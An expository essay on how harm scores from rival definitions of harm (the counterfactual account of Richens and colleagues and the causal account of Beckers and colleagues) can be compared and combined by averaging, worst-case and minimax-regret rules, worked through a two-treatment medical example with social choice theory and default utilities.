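# Comparing the Size of Harms Across Rival Definitions of Harm

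## Rival definitions of harm and why their numbers cannot simply be combined

Harm is a basic term in medical ethics, in law and in the rules that governments and companies write for AI systems, yet it has no agreed definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. It also quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the concept "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks it should be abandoned. Anyone who wants a machine to avoid harm still needs the concept, defined precisely enough to produce a number, and researchers have written several such definitions. An agent that is unsure which definition is right might combine their results, for instance by averaging, but that only makes sense if a harm of 1 under one definition can be compared with a harm of 1 under another.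 Philosophers faced an older form of this problem when they asked how a person torn between moral theories should act.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour Treatment 1 because it does less harm.

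In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept that explanation but calculate different values for the harm each treatment does. Richens and colleagues put the harm at 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.10 for Treatment 2, while Beckers and colleagues put it at 0.16 and 0.20.

The arithmetic behind the four figures is correct. The figures depend on what would happen to each patient under each option, which cannot be worked out from survival rates alone. Richens and colleagues suppose that three independent facts about a patient, perhaps genetic ones, determine these outcomes. Half of the patients are robust and recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to Treatment 1, which has no effect on them. Twenty per cent are allergic to Treatment 2, which kills them. Multiplying these shares sorts every hundred patients into six groups.

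| Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 4 | die | die | die |

For example, the 16 patients in the fifth row are not robust (0.5), are resistant to Treatment 1 (0.4) and are not allergic to Treatment 2 (0.8). The columns add up to 50 deaths without treatment and 20 under each treatment, as they should.

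Richens and colleagues use a *counterfactual* definition of harm. An action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent taken a default action instead, which in this example is not treating her. The size of the harm is the utility she would have had under the default minus the utility she actually has, or zero if the difference is negative, averaged over the ways things might be for her. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a treatment's score is the share of patients who die on it and would have lived without it. The groups of 16 and 4 die on Treatment 1, but all of them would have died anyway, so its score is 0. The groups of 10, 6 and 4 die on Treatment 2, and only the 10 would have lived without it, so its score is 0.10.

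Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm and prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Suppose Treatment 1 saves 30 patients in a hundred and harms none, while Treatment 2 saves 40 and harms 10. Both have a net gain of 30, so a decision-maker who looks only at survival cannot tell them apart.

Beckers and colleagues use a *causal* definition. An action harms a person if it causes her to end up below a default level of utility and, under their test of causation, some alternative would have gone better for her. The size of the harm is the gap between her actual utility and either the default level or the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts. For the two treatments, they set the default level at being cured, so every death that a treatment causes counts as a harm of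 1. They must still determine which deaths each treatment causes.

Under the familiar "but-for" test, an action caused a person's death if the person would have lived without it. The test has trouble with cases where one cause acts before another can. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs what turns out to be a refugee camp, when a nearby rebel group was about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died without the bombing, so by the but-for test the bombing did not cause their deaths. The definition Beckers and colleagues propose, which builds on Halpern's earlier work on causation, lets one hold certain facts as they actually were (here, that the rebels never attacked) and ask what would have happened without the bombing. The refugees would have lived, so by this definition the bombing did cause their deaths.

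Treatment 2 works like the drone. When it kills a patient, it forestalls whatever the disease would have done, so Beckers and colleagues count it as the cause of all 20 deaths, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed. That gives 0.20. Treatment 1 either cures a patient or leaves the disease alone. Of the 20 patients who die on it, 16 would have lived on Treatment 2, so choosing Treatment 1 caused their deaths even by the ordinary but-for test. The other 4 die under every option, and holding other facts fixed would not change that, so Treatment 1 did not cause their deaths. That gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

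### What separates the two definitions

Both definitions count deaths among the same hundred patients, but they differ in which options they compare an action with and in what they treat as causing a death. The table lets us change one of these at a time. If we keep the but-for test but compare each treatment with every available option, instead of only with no treatment, both treatments score 0.16. For Treatment 2, that is because 10 of the patients it kills would have lived untreated and another 6 would have lived on Treatment 1. Neither paper gives this intermediate result, but it follows from the table. The wider comparison therefore accounts for all of Treatment 1's rise from 0 to 0.16. The remaining gap between the treatments comes from what counts as causing a death, because the 4 patients in the bottom row die under every option but are killed by the drug only under Treatment 2, and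 by the disease under Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues reject both changes. They argue that comparing a drug with every option means judging it against the best choice for each individual patient. That might be fair to a doctor who could see all three hidden facts, they say, but it is not how medicine measures harm. Trials compare a drug with a placebo or control group. If a drug does worse than a rival in some group of patients, doctors call it less effective for that group, and they call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment.

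They object to the extra move in the causal test with a story about a drowning soldier. His officer stands on the bank while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. That is hard to accept, about as hard as the conclusion that the drone did the refugees no harm, though Richens and colleagues do have a separate measure, which traces harm along particular causal paths, for situations too complicated for their basic definition.

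The dispute is unresolved. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, still define the harm that an AI system expects from a decision counterfactually, against a baseline decision, but note that other accounts exist. Some uncertainty between the two definitions seems reasonable, and this kind of agent has to act under that uncertainty.

When both treatments are available, the uncertainty does not affect the choice, because Treatment 1 has the lower score on either definition. The uncertainty does matter if the choice is only between Treatment 2 and no treatment. On the counterfactual definition, giving no treatment scores 0, since it is compared with itself, and Treatment 2 scores 0.10. On the causal definition, with being cured still the default, Treatment 2 still scores 0.20, because it acts before the disease does. Of the 50 patients who die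 untreated, Treatment 2 would have saved 40 (the 24 and the 16), and the other 10 are allergic and would have died either way, so giving no treatment scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Beckers and colleagues do not give this last figure; we calculated it under their assumption that the effects of the different options are independent of one another.

| | Counterfactual definition | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|
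| No treatment | 0 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These scores depend heavily on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, the death rates would be the same, but Treatment 2 would score 0.20 on the counterfactual definition and giving no treatment would score 0.50 on the causal one. If no allergic patient were robust, those scores would be 0 and 0.30. An agent that knows only how many patients die under each option therefore cannot compute either score.

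### Harm concepts, scales and exchange rates

A *harm concept* is a definition of harm precise enough to score actions. Definitions of deception can play the same role. A *harm score* is the number an action gets under a harm concept, with higher numbers worse. *Credence* is the probability the agent gives to a harm concept being the right one. The *expected harm* of an action is the average of its harm scores under the rival concepts, weighted by credence. Under the *worst-case rule*, the agent chooses the action whose highest harm score under any concept is lowest.

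For an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each concept, not treating has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, so the agent should treat. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice, because the highest harm under either concept is 0.40 for not treating and 0.20 for Treatment 2.

Both calculations assumed an *exchange rate* of one to one, where the exchange rate is the number of units of harm under one concept that equal one unit under another. Suppose one unit of counterfactual harm is as bad as five units of causal harm. In causal units, Treatment 2's counterfactual score becomes 0.50. Its expected harm rises to 0.35, compared with 0.20 for no treatment, and its worst score is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for no treatment. Under both rules, leaving the patient untreated is now the better choice, even though the patients,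 the drug and the agent's credences are the same as before.

Someone might set the exchange rate at five, even though both concepts measure harm in deaths, because they include different deaths. Under the counterfactual concept, with no treatment as the default, a unit of harm is always a patient who would have lived had the doctor done nothing. Under the causal concept, it may also be a patient who died of the disease because the doctor chose the wrong drug or no drug. A person could hold that if the counterfactual concept is right, harm is narrower and graver, closer to killing, and each case deserves more weight. The framework of Richens and colleagues allows for this, because its agent maximises utility minus λ times harm, where λ is a "harm aversion" set by the user. If an agent would use one λ on learning that the counterfactual concept was correct and a smaller λ on learning that the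 causal one was, the ratio between them is an exchange rate that neither definition fixes.

A more general obstacle is where such numbers come from. In decision theory, a utility is often only a record of preferences. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes from worst to best and is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and tossing a coin between the other two. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent those preferences, but so do 10, 13 and 16, because the order is the same and the middle number is still halfway between the others. Adding any constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by any positive constant, loses no information, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit loses none. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, write these changes as k × CW + c, where CW is the original score, k is any positive number and c is any number. They call a scale that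 allows these changes and no others an interval scale.

When only one set of numbers is used, its scale doesn't matter, because every version leads to the same choices. But if two sets are averaged, someone who uses one of them has no reason to object to multiplying it by a hundred, and the average will then follow that set in nearly every case.

Unlike bare utilities, harm scores have a meaningful *zero point*, which is whatever the concept counts as no harm. A harm score is the difference between two utilities, so adding a constant to every utility, including the default level, leaves the score unchanged. However, the zero point depends on the choice of default, and changing the default can reverse a ranking. The two concepts also put the zero point in different places. For example, a patient who dies untreated, and whom Treatment 2 would have cured, scores 0 on the counterfactual concept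 and 1 on the causal one. The *unit*, or the size of one step on the scale, is still arbitrary. If Richens and colleagues had given survival a utility of 10 instead of 1, their 0.10 would have been 1, and their argument would not have changed.

### The same problem in moral theory

Philosophers call this the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*, the problem of comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories. They usually measure the stakes by *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a trolley case. You can save five people by killing one, and you divide your credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. One natural approach is to choose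 the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, the average over theories weighted by credence. Which option that is depends on whether four extra deaths matter more on the utilitarian view than breaking the prohibition does on the other. It is unclear what could make either answer true, especially when at least one theory must be false.

Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act on doubtful moral principles, and the question came back in the late twentieth. James Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) were early sceptics about comparing theories, and John Broome took up the doubt again in *Climate Matters*. Gracely concluded that people should just follow the theory they find most probable. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) brought sustained attention to the subject. On the other side from the sceptics, Lockhart, Jacob Ross,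 Andrew Sepielli, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have all defended some version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They acknowledge that the difficulty is substantial, and Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* lists comparing values across theories among the three most serious worries about the approach.

The sceptics have argued partly from examples. For some pairs of theories there is no obvious comparison, and for others the natural comparison makes one theory outweigh the other in every decision. MacAskill and colleagues answer that such examples can only show that comparison sometimes fails, and they offer examples where it seems to succeed. If two utilitarians agree about everything except whether animals count, it would be strange to deny that saving a human life matters equally on both views. People also immediately understand the remark that James thinks extramarital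 sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination, and this remark compares the size of a wrong across two moral outlooks.

The sceptics argue more generally that each theory's unit is arbitrary because, as explained above, its scores can be shifted and stretched, so no fact could settle how the units relate. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would rule out the easy cases as well as the hard ones, but they admit that what makes the easy cases easy remains a puzzle. Economists have long faced a similar puzzle when comparing one person's utility with another's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) treats the two problems as formally the same and proposes rescaling every set of scores to the same variance in both.

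Rival harm concepts are in some ways an easier case than rival moral theories. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute prohibitions may have no common unit of measurement. The counterfactual and causal concepts both measure outcomes in deaths and share the same table of who would die under which option. On both concepts, the deaths of the 10 patients whom Treatment 2 kills and who would have lived untreated each count as a full unit of harm. But the two concepts use different baselines and different tests of causation. In the choice between Treatment 2 and no treatment, those differences account for every death in dispute: the 40 that the causal concept attributes to the doctor who withholds the drug, and the 10 allergic patients whom the drug kills but whom the disease would otherwise have killed.

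## What averaging and worst-case rules each require of a scale

No treatment scores 0 on the counterfactual concept and 0.40 on the causal one, while Treatment 2 scores 0.10 and 0.20. If a unit of counterfactual harm equals one unit of causal harm, averaging and the worst-case rule both favour Treatment 2. If it equals five, both favour no treatment. At exchange rates in between, the two rules can disagree because they depend on different features of a scale.

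### Stretching and shifting one concept's scores

Let h₁(a) be the counterfactual score of an action a, let h₂(a) be its causal score, and let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's credences in the two concepts. The expected harm of a is

p₁h₁(a) + p₂h₂(a).

Now replace every counterfactual score h₁ with kh₁ + c. The number k, which must be positive, stretches the scale, and c shifts it. Expected harm becomes p₁kh₁(a) + p₁c + p₂h₂(a). The term p₁c is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent subtracts the expected harm of b from that of a:

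p₁k[h₁(a) − h₁(b)] + p₂[h₂(a) − h₂(b)].

The shift drops out but k remains, so an agent that averages needs a common unit for the two concepts but not a common zero point. A footnote in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the same point about moral theories. Differences in choiceworthiness between options must be comparable, but absolute levels do not matter.

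Treatment 2 is worse than no treatment by 0.10k on the counterfactual concept and better by 0.20 on the causal one. If the agent has equal credence in the two concepts, it avoids Treatment 2 when k exceeds 2, because 0.10k is then more than 0.20.

Credence and unit enter the formula only as the product p₁k. An agent with equal credences and k = 2 ranks every pair of actions exactly as an agent with k = 1 and a credence of two-thirds in the counterfactual concept. This matters for proposals that adjust the credences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) assumes that an AI agent's utility function was shaped by a credence-weighted combination of ethical theories, worked out on simulated scenarios. It argues that the right credences may vary with the agent's situation. Credence in utilitarianism, for example, might depend on how uncertain an action's wider consequences are. Halving a credence relative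 to its rival affects choices in the same way as halving that theory's unit, so adjusting the credences carefully achieves little if the exchange rate was arbitrary.

The worst-case rule compares the levels of the options' highest scores. The highest score for no treatment is 0.40 and the highest for Treatment 2 is 0.20, both from the causal concept. If the counterfactual scores are multiplied by k, Treatment 2's highest score becomes the larger of 0.10k and 0.20, which exceeds 0.40 only when k is greater than 4. When k is between 2 and 4, an agent that averages withholds the drug, while an agent that follows the worst-case rule gives it.

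If c is added to every counterfactual score, the highest score for no treatment is the larger of c and 0.40, and the highest score for Treatment 2 is the larger of 0.10 + c and 0.20. Once c exceeds 0.30, the worst-case rule switches to no treatment, even though Treatment 2 is still worse by 0.10 on the counterfactual concept and better by 0.20 on the other.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the same effect in a robot that is unsure which reward function its designer intended and plans for the worst candidate. Shifting the numbers that describe each option does not change a plan based on average reward, but it can change the worst-case plan. If the shift sets one of two options to zero, the robot picks that option unless every candidate reward function favours the other. The same happens with the treatments. Subtracting the scores of no treatment from both options gives (0; 0) for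 no treatment and (0.10; −0.20) for Treatment 2, so the worst-case rule picks no treatment. Subtracting the scores of Treatment 2 instead gives (0; 0) for Treatment 2 and (−0.10; 0.20) for no treatment, so the rule picks Treatment 2. As the paper puts it, "Rewards need a reference point." The next section covers how to choose one.

The worst-case rule is more robust in another respect. It depends only on which numbers are larger, so an increasing transformation does not change its choice, provided the agent applies the same transformation to every concept. For example, if the agent takes the square root of all four scores, no treatment has 0 and 0.63, Treatment 2 has 0.32 and 0.45, and the worst-case rule still picks Treatment 2. Under averaging, however, the expected harms become 0.32 for no treatment and 0.38 for Treatment 2, so the agent now withholds the drug.

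*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a narrower version for reinforcement learning agents that must do well under the worst reward function in a set. Scaling and shifting all the reward functions in the same way leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper adds that this is different from being robust to all such transformations at once. The result does not cover cases where only one reward function is rescaled.

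### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage suggested a third rule, *minimax regret*, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) show how to calculate regret for payoffs by subtracting each payoff in a column from the best one in that column. For harm scores, the best is the lowest, so an option's regret under a concept is its score minus the lowest score that any option gets under that concept.

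Giving no treatment has a regret of 0 on the counterfactual concept and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 on the causal one. Treatment 2 has regrets of 0.10 and 0, so the rule picks it. A constant added to one concept's scores cancels in the subtraction, but multiplying the counterfactual scores by k changes Treatment 2's regret on that concept to 0.10k, and the choice switches to giving no treatment when k exceeds 2.

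| Change to the scores | Averaging, equal credences | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply counterfactual scores by k | Avoids Treatment 2 if k > 2 | Avoids Treatment 2 if k > 4 | Avoids Treatment 2 if k > 2 |
| Add c to counterfactual scores | No change | Avoids Treatment 2 if c > 0.30 | No change |
| Take the square root of every score | Avoids Treatment 2 | No change | Avoids Treatment 2 |

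Averaging and minimax regret agree throughout the table because there are only two options and two concepts, with equal credences. Both rules then choose the option that does better under the concept with the larger gap between the options. They can disagree when the credences differ, because minimax regret does not use credences, or when there are more than two options.

A third option can reverse the order of the first two. At k = 3, no treatment has scores of (0; 0.40) and Treatment 2 has scores of (0.30; 0.20), so their largest regrets are 0.20 and 0.30, and the agent withholds the drug. Adding a hypothetical option with scores of (0.60; 0), while holding the other scores fixed, lowers the minimum causal score to 0 and so raises the largest regret of no treatment to 0.40. The largest regret of Treatment 2 stays at 0.30, and that of the added option is 0.60. Adding an option that the agent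 would never choose therefore switches its choice from no treatment to Treatment 2.

### Comparing units and levels in social choice theory

Economists proved general versions of these results while studying how a society should rank policies that affect people differently. In the framework Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, a rule ranks policies from a table with one number for each person under each policy. An "invariance" condition lists the changes to the table that must not affect the ranking. The more changes it lists, the less the ranking can depend on comparisons between different people's numbers.

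*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 2002) points out that the framework can be read as a theory of decisions with several objectives, so the numbers need not measure anyone's wellbeing. Harm concepts can therefore take the place of people, actions can take the place of policies, and a lower harm score can stand for a higher utility. One of the main theorems adapts work on a single uncertain agent by the mathematician John Milnor, who studied such problems at least as early as *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951).

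d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, assume a finite number of people and at least three options, and they require a complete, consistent ranking for every possible table of numbers. Restated for harm concepts, their other assumptions are as follows. *Independence* means that the ranking of two actions depends only on those two actions' scores. *Strong Pareto* means that if one action scores no higher than another on any concept, and lower on at least one, it ranks as better. *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference which concept gave which scores, which amounts to equal credence. *Separability* means that a concept that gives every action the same score has no influence on the ranking.

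| Changes that must not affect the ranking | Other assumptions | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate shift and stretch for each concept | Independence, strong Pareto | One concept has its way whenever it prefers one action to another |
| A separate shift for each concept, with one stretch for all | Independence, strong Pareto, anonymity | Lowest total score |
| Any increasing transformation, the same for all | Independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, and a ban on the most optimistic rule | Lowest worst score, with ties settled by the next worst |

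The first row is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in a version that allows for measured utilities. Arrow had assumed that each person only ranks the options. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each person has a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, a result he recalls in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999). Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why. Within one scale, a difference is large only in comparison with another difference, which takes at least three options, and independence lets the rule use only two. Likewise, having each harm concept produce numbers, and not just a ranking, doesn't help until something connects their scales.

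A common zero point does not provide the connection either. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if every concept has the same zero but its own unit, the rule is no better off than with no comparison at all. Their proof depends on being able to move the common zero. Doubling a scale around 0 and then halving it around 1 turns x into x + 0.5, so being free to stretch a scale around a movable zero also means being free to shift it. The proof would not cover two harm concepts that agree on a fixed zero, as they might with "nobody was harmed". Even then, averaging and the worst-case rule still require information about the unit, because the thresholds of 2 and 4 for k were calculated with both zeros fixed.

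The second row gives averaging with equal weights. Roberts reports that if the agent drops anonymity and assumes only that no single concept decides everything, the remaining rules are weighted sums. The weights can be credences, though the theorem doesn't require this. Minimax regret is also unaffected by separate shifts and treats concepts alike, but the table omits it because it violates independence, as the invented third option showed.

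The rule in the third row, *leximin*, is the worst-case rule with a tie-breaker. Without the last assumption, the others also allow *leximax*, which judges each action by its lowest score under any concept. On our figures, leximax selects the option of no treatment, because that option's lowest score is 0 while Treatment 2's is 0.10. An agent that can compare levels is therefore not committed to guarding against the worst case unless it also accepts the last assumption.

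A scale that allows comparisons of both levels and units makes few new rules possible. Roberts notes that, with separability, a rule can focus only on the worst score, the best score or the total.

These theorems assume the rule must work for every possible table of scores. The counterfactual and causal concepts produce a much smaller set of tables, because both rely on the same facts about who dies under which option. The impossibility in the first row is therefore less of a problem here than in Arrow's original setting, since those shared facts may supply the missing comparison.

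### How much comparison one decision needs

For a single choice, an agent often needs much less than a full exchange rate. To choose between the two options by averaging with equal credences, it needs to know only whether a gap of 0.10 in counterfactual harm is worse than a gap of 0.20 in causal harm. To use the worst-case rule, it needs to know only whether a counterfactual score of 0.10 is worse than a causal score of 0.40.

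Roberts proves that this shortcut for averaging does not extend far. If a rule can use only the order of the gaps between the two options, from largest to smallest, then the only rule that meets the usual conditions gives equal weight to two people and none to anyone else. With three concepts of equal credence, the largest gap might favour one action and the other two might favour its rival. The order alone doesn't show whether the two smaller gaps add up to more than the largest.

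An approximate exchange rate is sometimes enough. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed a range of assumptions between full comparison and none. In his example of the burning of Rome, we can be sure that Nero gained less than all the other Romans lost, without knowing how to convert one person's utility into another's. In one version, the ratio between any two people's units lies within known limits, and the rule ranks two options only if their order is the same at every permitted ratio. If a unit of counterfactual harm is worth between 0.6 and about 1.7 units of causal harm, an agent with equal credences can choose Treatment 2, since the whole range is below 2. If the range runs from 0.4 to 2.5, averaging doesn't settle the choice. As Pivato (2010) notes in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the resulting ranking is partial but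 settles more cases than the Pareto principle does. The Pareto principle can't rank Treatment 2 against no treatment, because the two concepts rank them differently.

Comparing levels may not be less demanding than comparing units, which would remove one reason to prefer the worst-case rule. d'Aspremont and Gevers rejected a similar argument for leximin. They thought that once any comparison between people is possible, the saving from comparing only levels is "illusory". *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels can compare differences too.

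For harm scores whose differences are already meaningful on each concept's own scale, the worst-case rule requires more than averaging does. The worst-case rule needs comparisons of level across concepts, and two matching points are enough to line up the scales. If a counterfactual score of 0 is as bad as a causal score of 0, and a counterfactual 0.10 is as bad as a causal 0.30, then one unit of counterfactual harm equals three units of causal harm everywhere on the scale. An agent that can compare levels throughout can therefore also average. A common unit is enough for averaging, but it doesn't determine how the zeros line up, so it isn't enough for comparing levels.

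### Doubt about probabilities and doubt about concepts

A well-known worst-case rule in economics avoids this problem. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) starts from a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People are offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and many would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this. If it were below a half, the best bet would be red from that urn, and if it were above a half, the best bet would be black from that urn.

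Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the share of black balls might be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from the second urn has minimum expected winnings of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. In symbols, the value of an act f is the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over the probability distributions P in the set C.

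This formula contains only one utility function, u. Replacing u with ku + c, where k is positive, multiplies every expected utility in the set by k and adds c. The minimum changes in the same way, so every ranking stays the same. The theory leaves the scale of u arbitrary, as ordinary expected utility theory does, but this is harmless because a change of scale affects all the distributions equally.

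The treatment example contains both doubt about the facts and doubt about the definition of harm. Suppose the agent is certain of the causal concept but doesn't know how often patients who are allergic to Treatment 2 are also robust enough to recover without it. Treatment 2 scores 0.20 whatever that frequency is, while giving no treatment could score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. The worst cases are 0.20 and 0.50, so the agent treats. Measuring harm in different units cannot change that, because both figures count deaths under the same definition. When the agent is unsure which definition is right, there are two functions in place of one u, and it is possible to rescale one without changing the other.

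An agent might still try to use the theory by treating "the counterfactual concept is right" and "the causal concept is right" as two possible states of the world. But the axiom Gilboa and Schmeidler introduce, certainty-independence, is then hard to apply. It requires that a preference between two acts stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant act. A constant act has the same outcome in every state and, in their setting, the same utility. The counterpart for harm concepts would be an action that is equally harmful whichever concept is right, and finding one requires a way to compare amounts of harm across the two concepts, which the agent lacks.

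### When a barely credible concept decides

The worst-case rule does not use credences as weights. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes an agent that is meant to consider how its actions affect others but is unsure how they value what it leaves behind. In the worst-case version, the agent takes the minimum over every value function with a probability above zero, so a value function with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one that is nearly certain.

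If k = 5 and the agent gives the counterfactual concept a credence of only 1%, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.203, and leaving the patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396. Averaging therefore favours the drug. Under the worst-case rule, the agent still compares 0.50 with 0.40 and leaves the patient untreated, despite being 99% sure that doing so is twice as harmful. Averaging would lead to the same choice at that credence only if k exceeded 198.

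The case for ignoring credence is strongest when the agent has little basis for assigning one. The statistician Abraham Wald, whom Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, thought the worst-case rule generally reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Nobody has a record of how often definitions of harm turn out to be correct, so a credence of 1% may be little more than a guess. The worst-case rule may also help avoid rare disasters, which is the reason *Be Considerate* gives for it.

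*Inverse Reward Design* offers some experimental support for this kind of caution. Its robot learned its task on a map of grass, dirt and a target, then was tested on a map that also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took the stated reward literally was liable to walk into the lava. One that planned for the worst of the reward functions compatible with its instructions reliably avoided it in the simplest tests, but every method had difficulty with harder versions in which the robot had to classify the terrain first. Probability still affected the cautious robot's plans, because it drew its candidate reward functions at random from those it considered possible, and this seldom produced very improbable ones.

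The paper acknowledges that the same caution would also make its robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Sometimes the worst case gives no basis for choosing between policies. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) describes a grid world in which every policy has the same worst possible outcome.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) report a central objection to the worst-case rule: it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They find that Milnor's derivation of the rule from a set of axioms works only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states is also consistent with the axioms. Adding a large enough constant to one harm concept's scores puts it in that position. For example, adding 0.50 to the counterfactual scores makes them 0.50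 and 0.60, both above any score the causal concept produces. The worst-case rule then depends on the counterfactual scores alone, but by Puppe and Schlag's result, Milnor's axioms would not require this.

One repair is to ignore whatever is too improbable. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* describes such a criterion, due to Heger, which neglects bad outcomes with a probability below a threshold α. An agent could likewise leave out any harm concept with a credence below, say, 5%. The 1% concept would then no longer rule out the drug, but the choice could flip when a credence moves from 4.9% to 5.1%. The choice would also depend on how finely the agent divides up its concepts. Three variants of the counterfactual definition with a credence of 4% each would all drop out, while a single definition with a credence of 12% would stay in and might determine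 the choice.

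## Choosing the zero point: harmful compared with what

Adding a constant to all of one concept's finished scores can change which option the worst-case rule picks, but not which option averaging picks. An agent that averages still has to choose a zero point, because harm is a shortfall, and a shortfall can't be calculated without a level or an action to measure it from.

### Default utilities

For the causal definition, Beckers and colleagues write the harm that an action does, compared with one alternative, as

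max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

Here u(o) is the utility of what actually happened, u(o′) is the utility of what the alternative would have led to, and d is the default utility. The formula applies if the action caused o rather than o′. It gives the gap described earlier, or zero if that gap is negative.

Their example of a restaurant tip shows how the default and the alternative each limit the shortfall. The default is the customary tip, $20 on a $100 bill. If Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, since she could not have given more. If she leaves $1 of it, the harm is $4, not $19. If she has $30, a $20 tip does no harm, although the waiter would have preferred $30.

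If harm were d − u(o), with no limits, raising the default d by 0.5 would add 0.5 to the harm of every option, and averaging would be unaffected. With the cut-off at zero, raising the default adds harm only where an outcome falls below the new level, so harm increases more for some options than for others.

A medical case shows the effect. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or operate. Surgery cures the patient completely, for a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient, for a utility of 0. Beckers and colleagues give these expected harms:

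| | Default of 1 | Default of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surgery | p | 0.5p |

As long as p is below 0.5, surgery does less harm than medication if the default is 1, but more if the default is 0.5. A default of 1 suits a patient who finds anything short of normal health unacceptable, while a default of 0.5 suits one who has taken the medication for some time and is used to it. Beckers and colleagues think that with a default of 0.5, the harm score captures the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed.

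The figures for a default of 1 measure only the shortfall from the default. If medication and surgery are the only options, the full formula gives lower numbers. A patient who dies in surgery would have had 0.5 on medication, so surgery's expected harm is 0.5p. On the simplest reading, medication does no harm to a patient whom surgery would have killed, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). With p = 0.1, the choice still switches from medication to surgery when the default rises above about 0.56 under both calculations.

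Suppose an agent is unsure which default is right and treats the two columns as rival harm concepts. Raising the default can never lower a score, so the concept with the higher default always gives the higher number. The worst-case rule therefore uses only that concept's scores, however little credence the agent gives it. Averaging also gives it more influence. With p = 0.1, the two options' scores differ by 0.40 at a default of 1 but by only 0.05 at a default of 0.5. At equal credence, the concept with the higher default has eight times the influence of the other, and the agent operates unless its credence in the higher default is below one in nine. Both concepts use the same utilities in the same unit, so the difference in influence comes entirely from the default.

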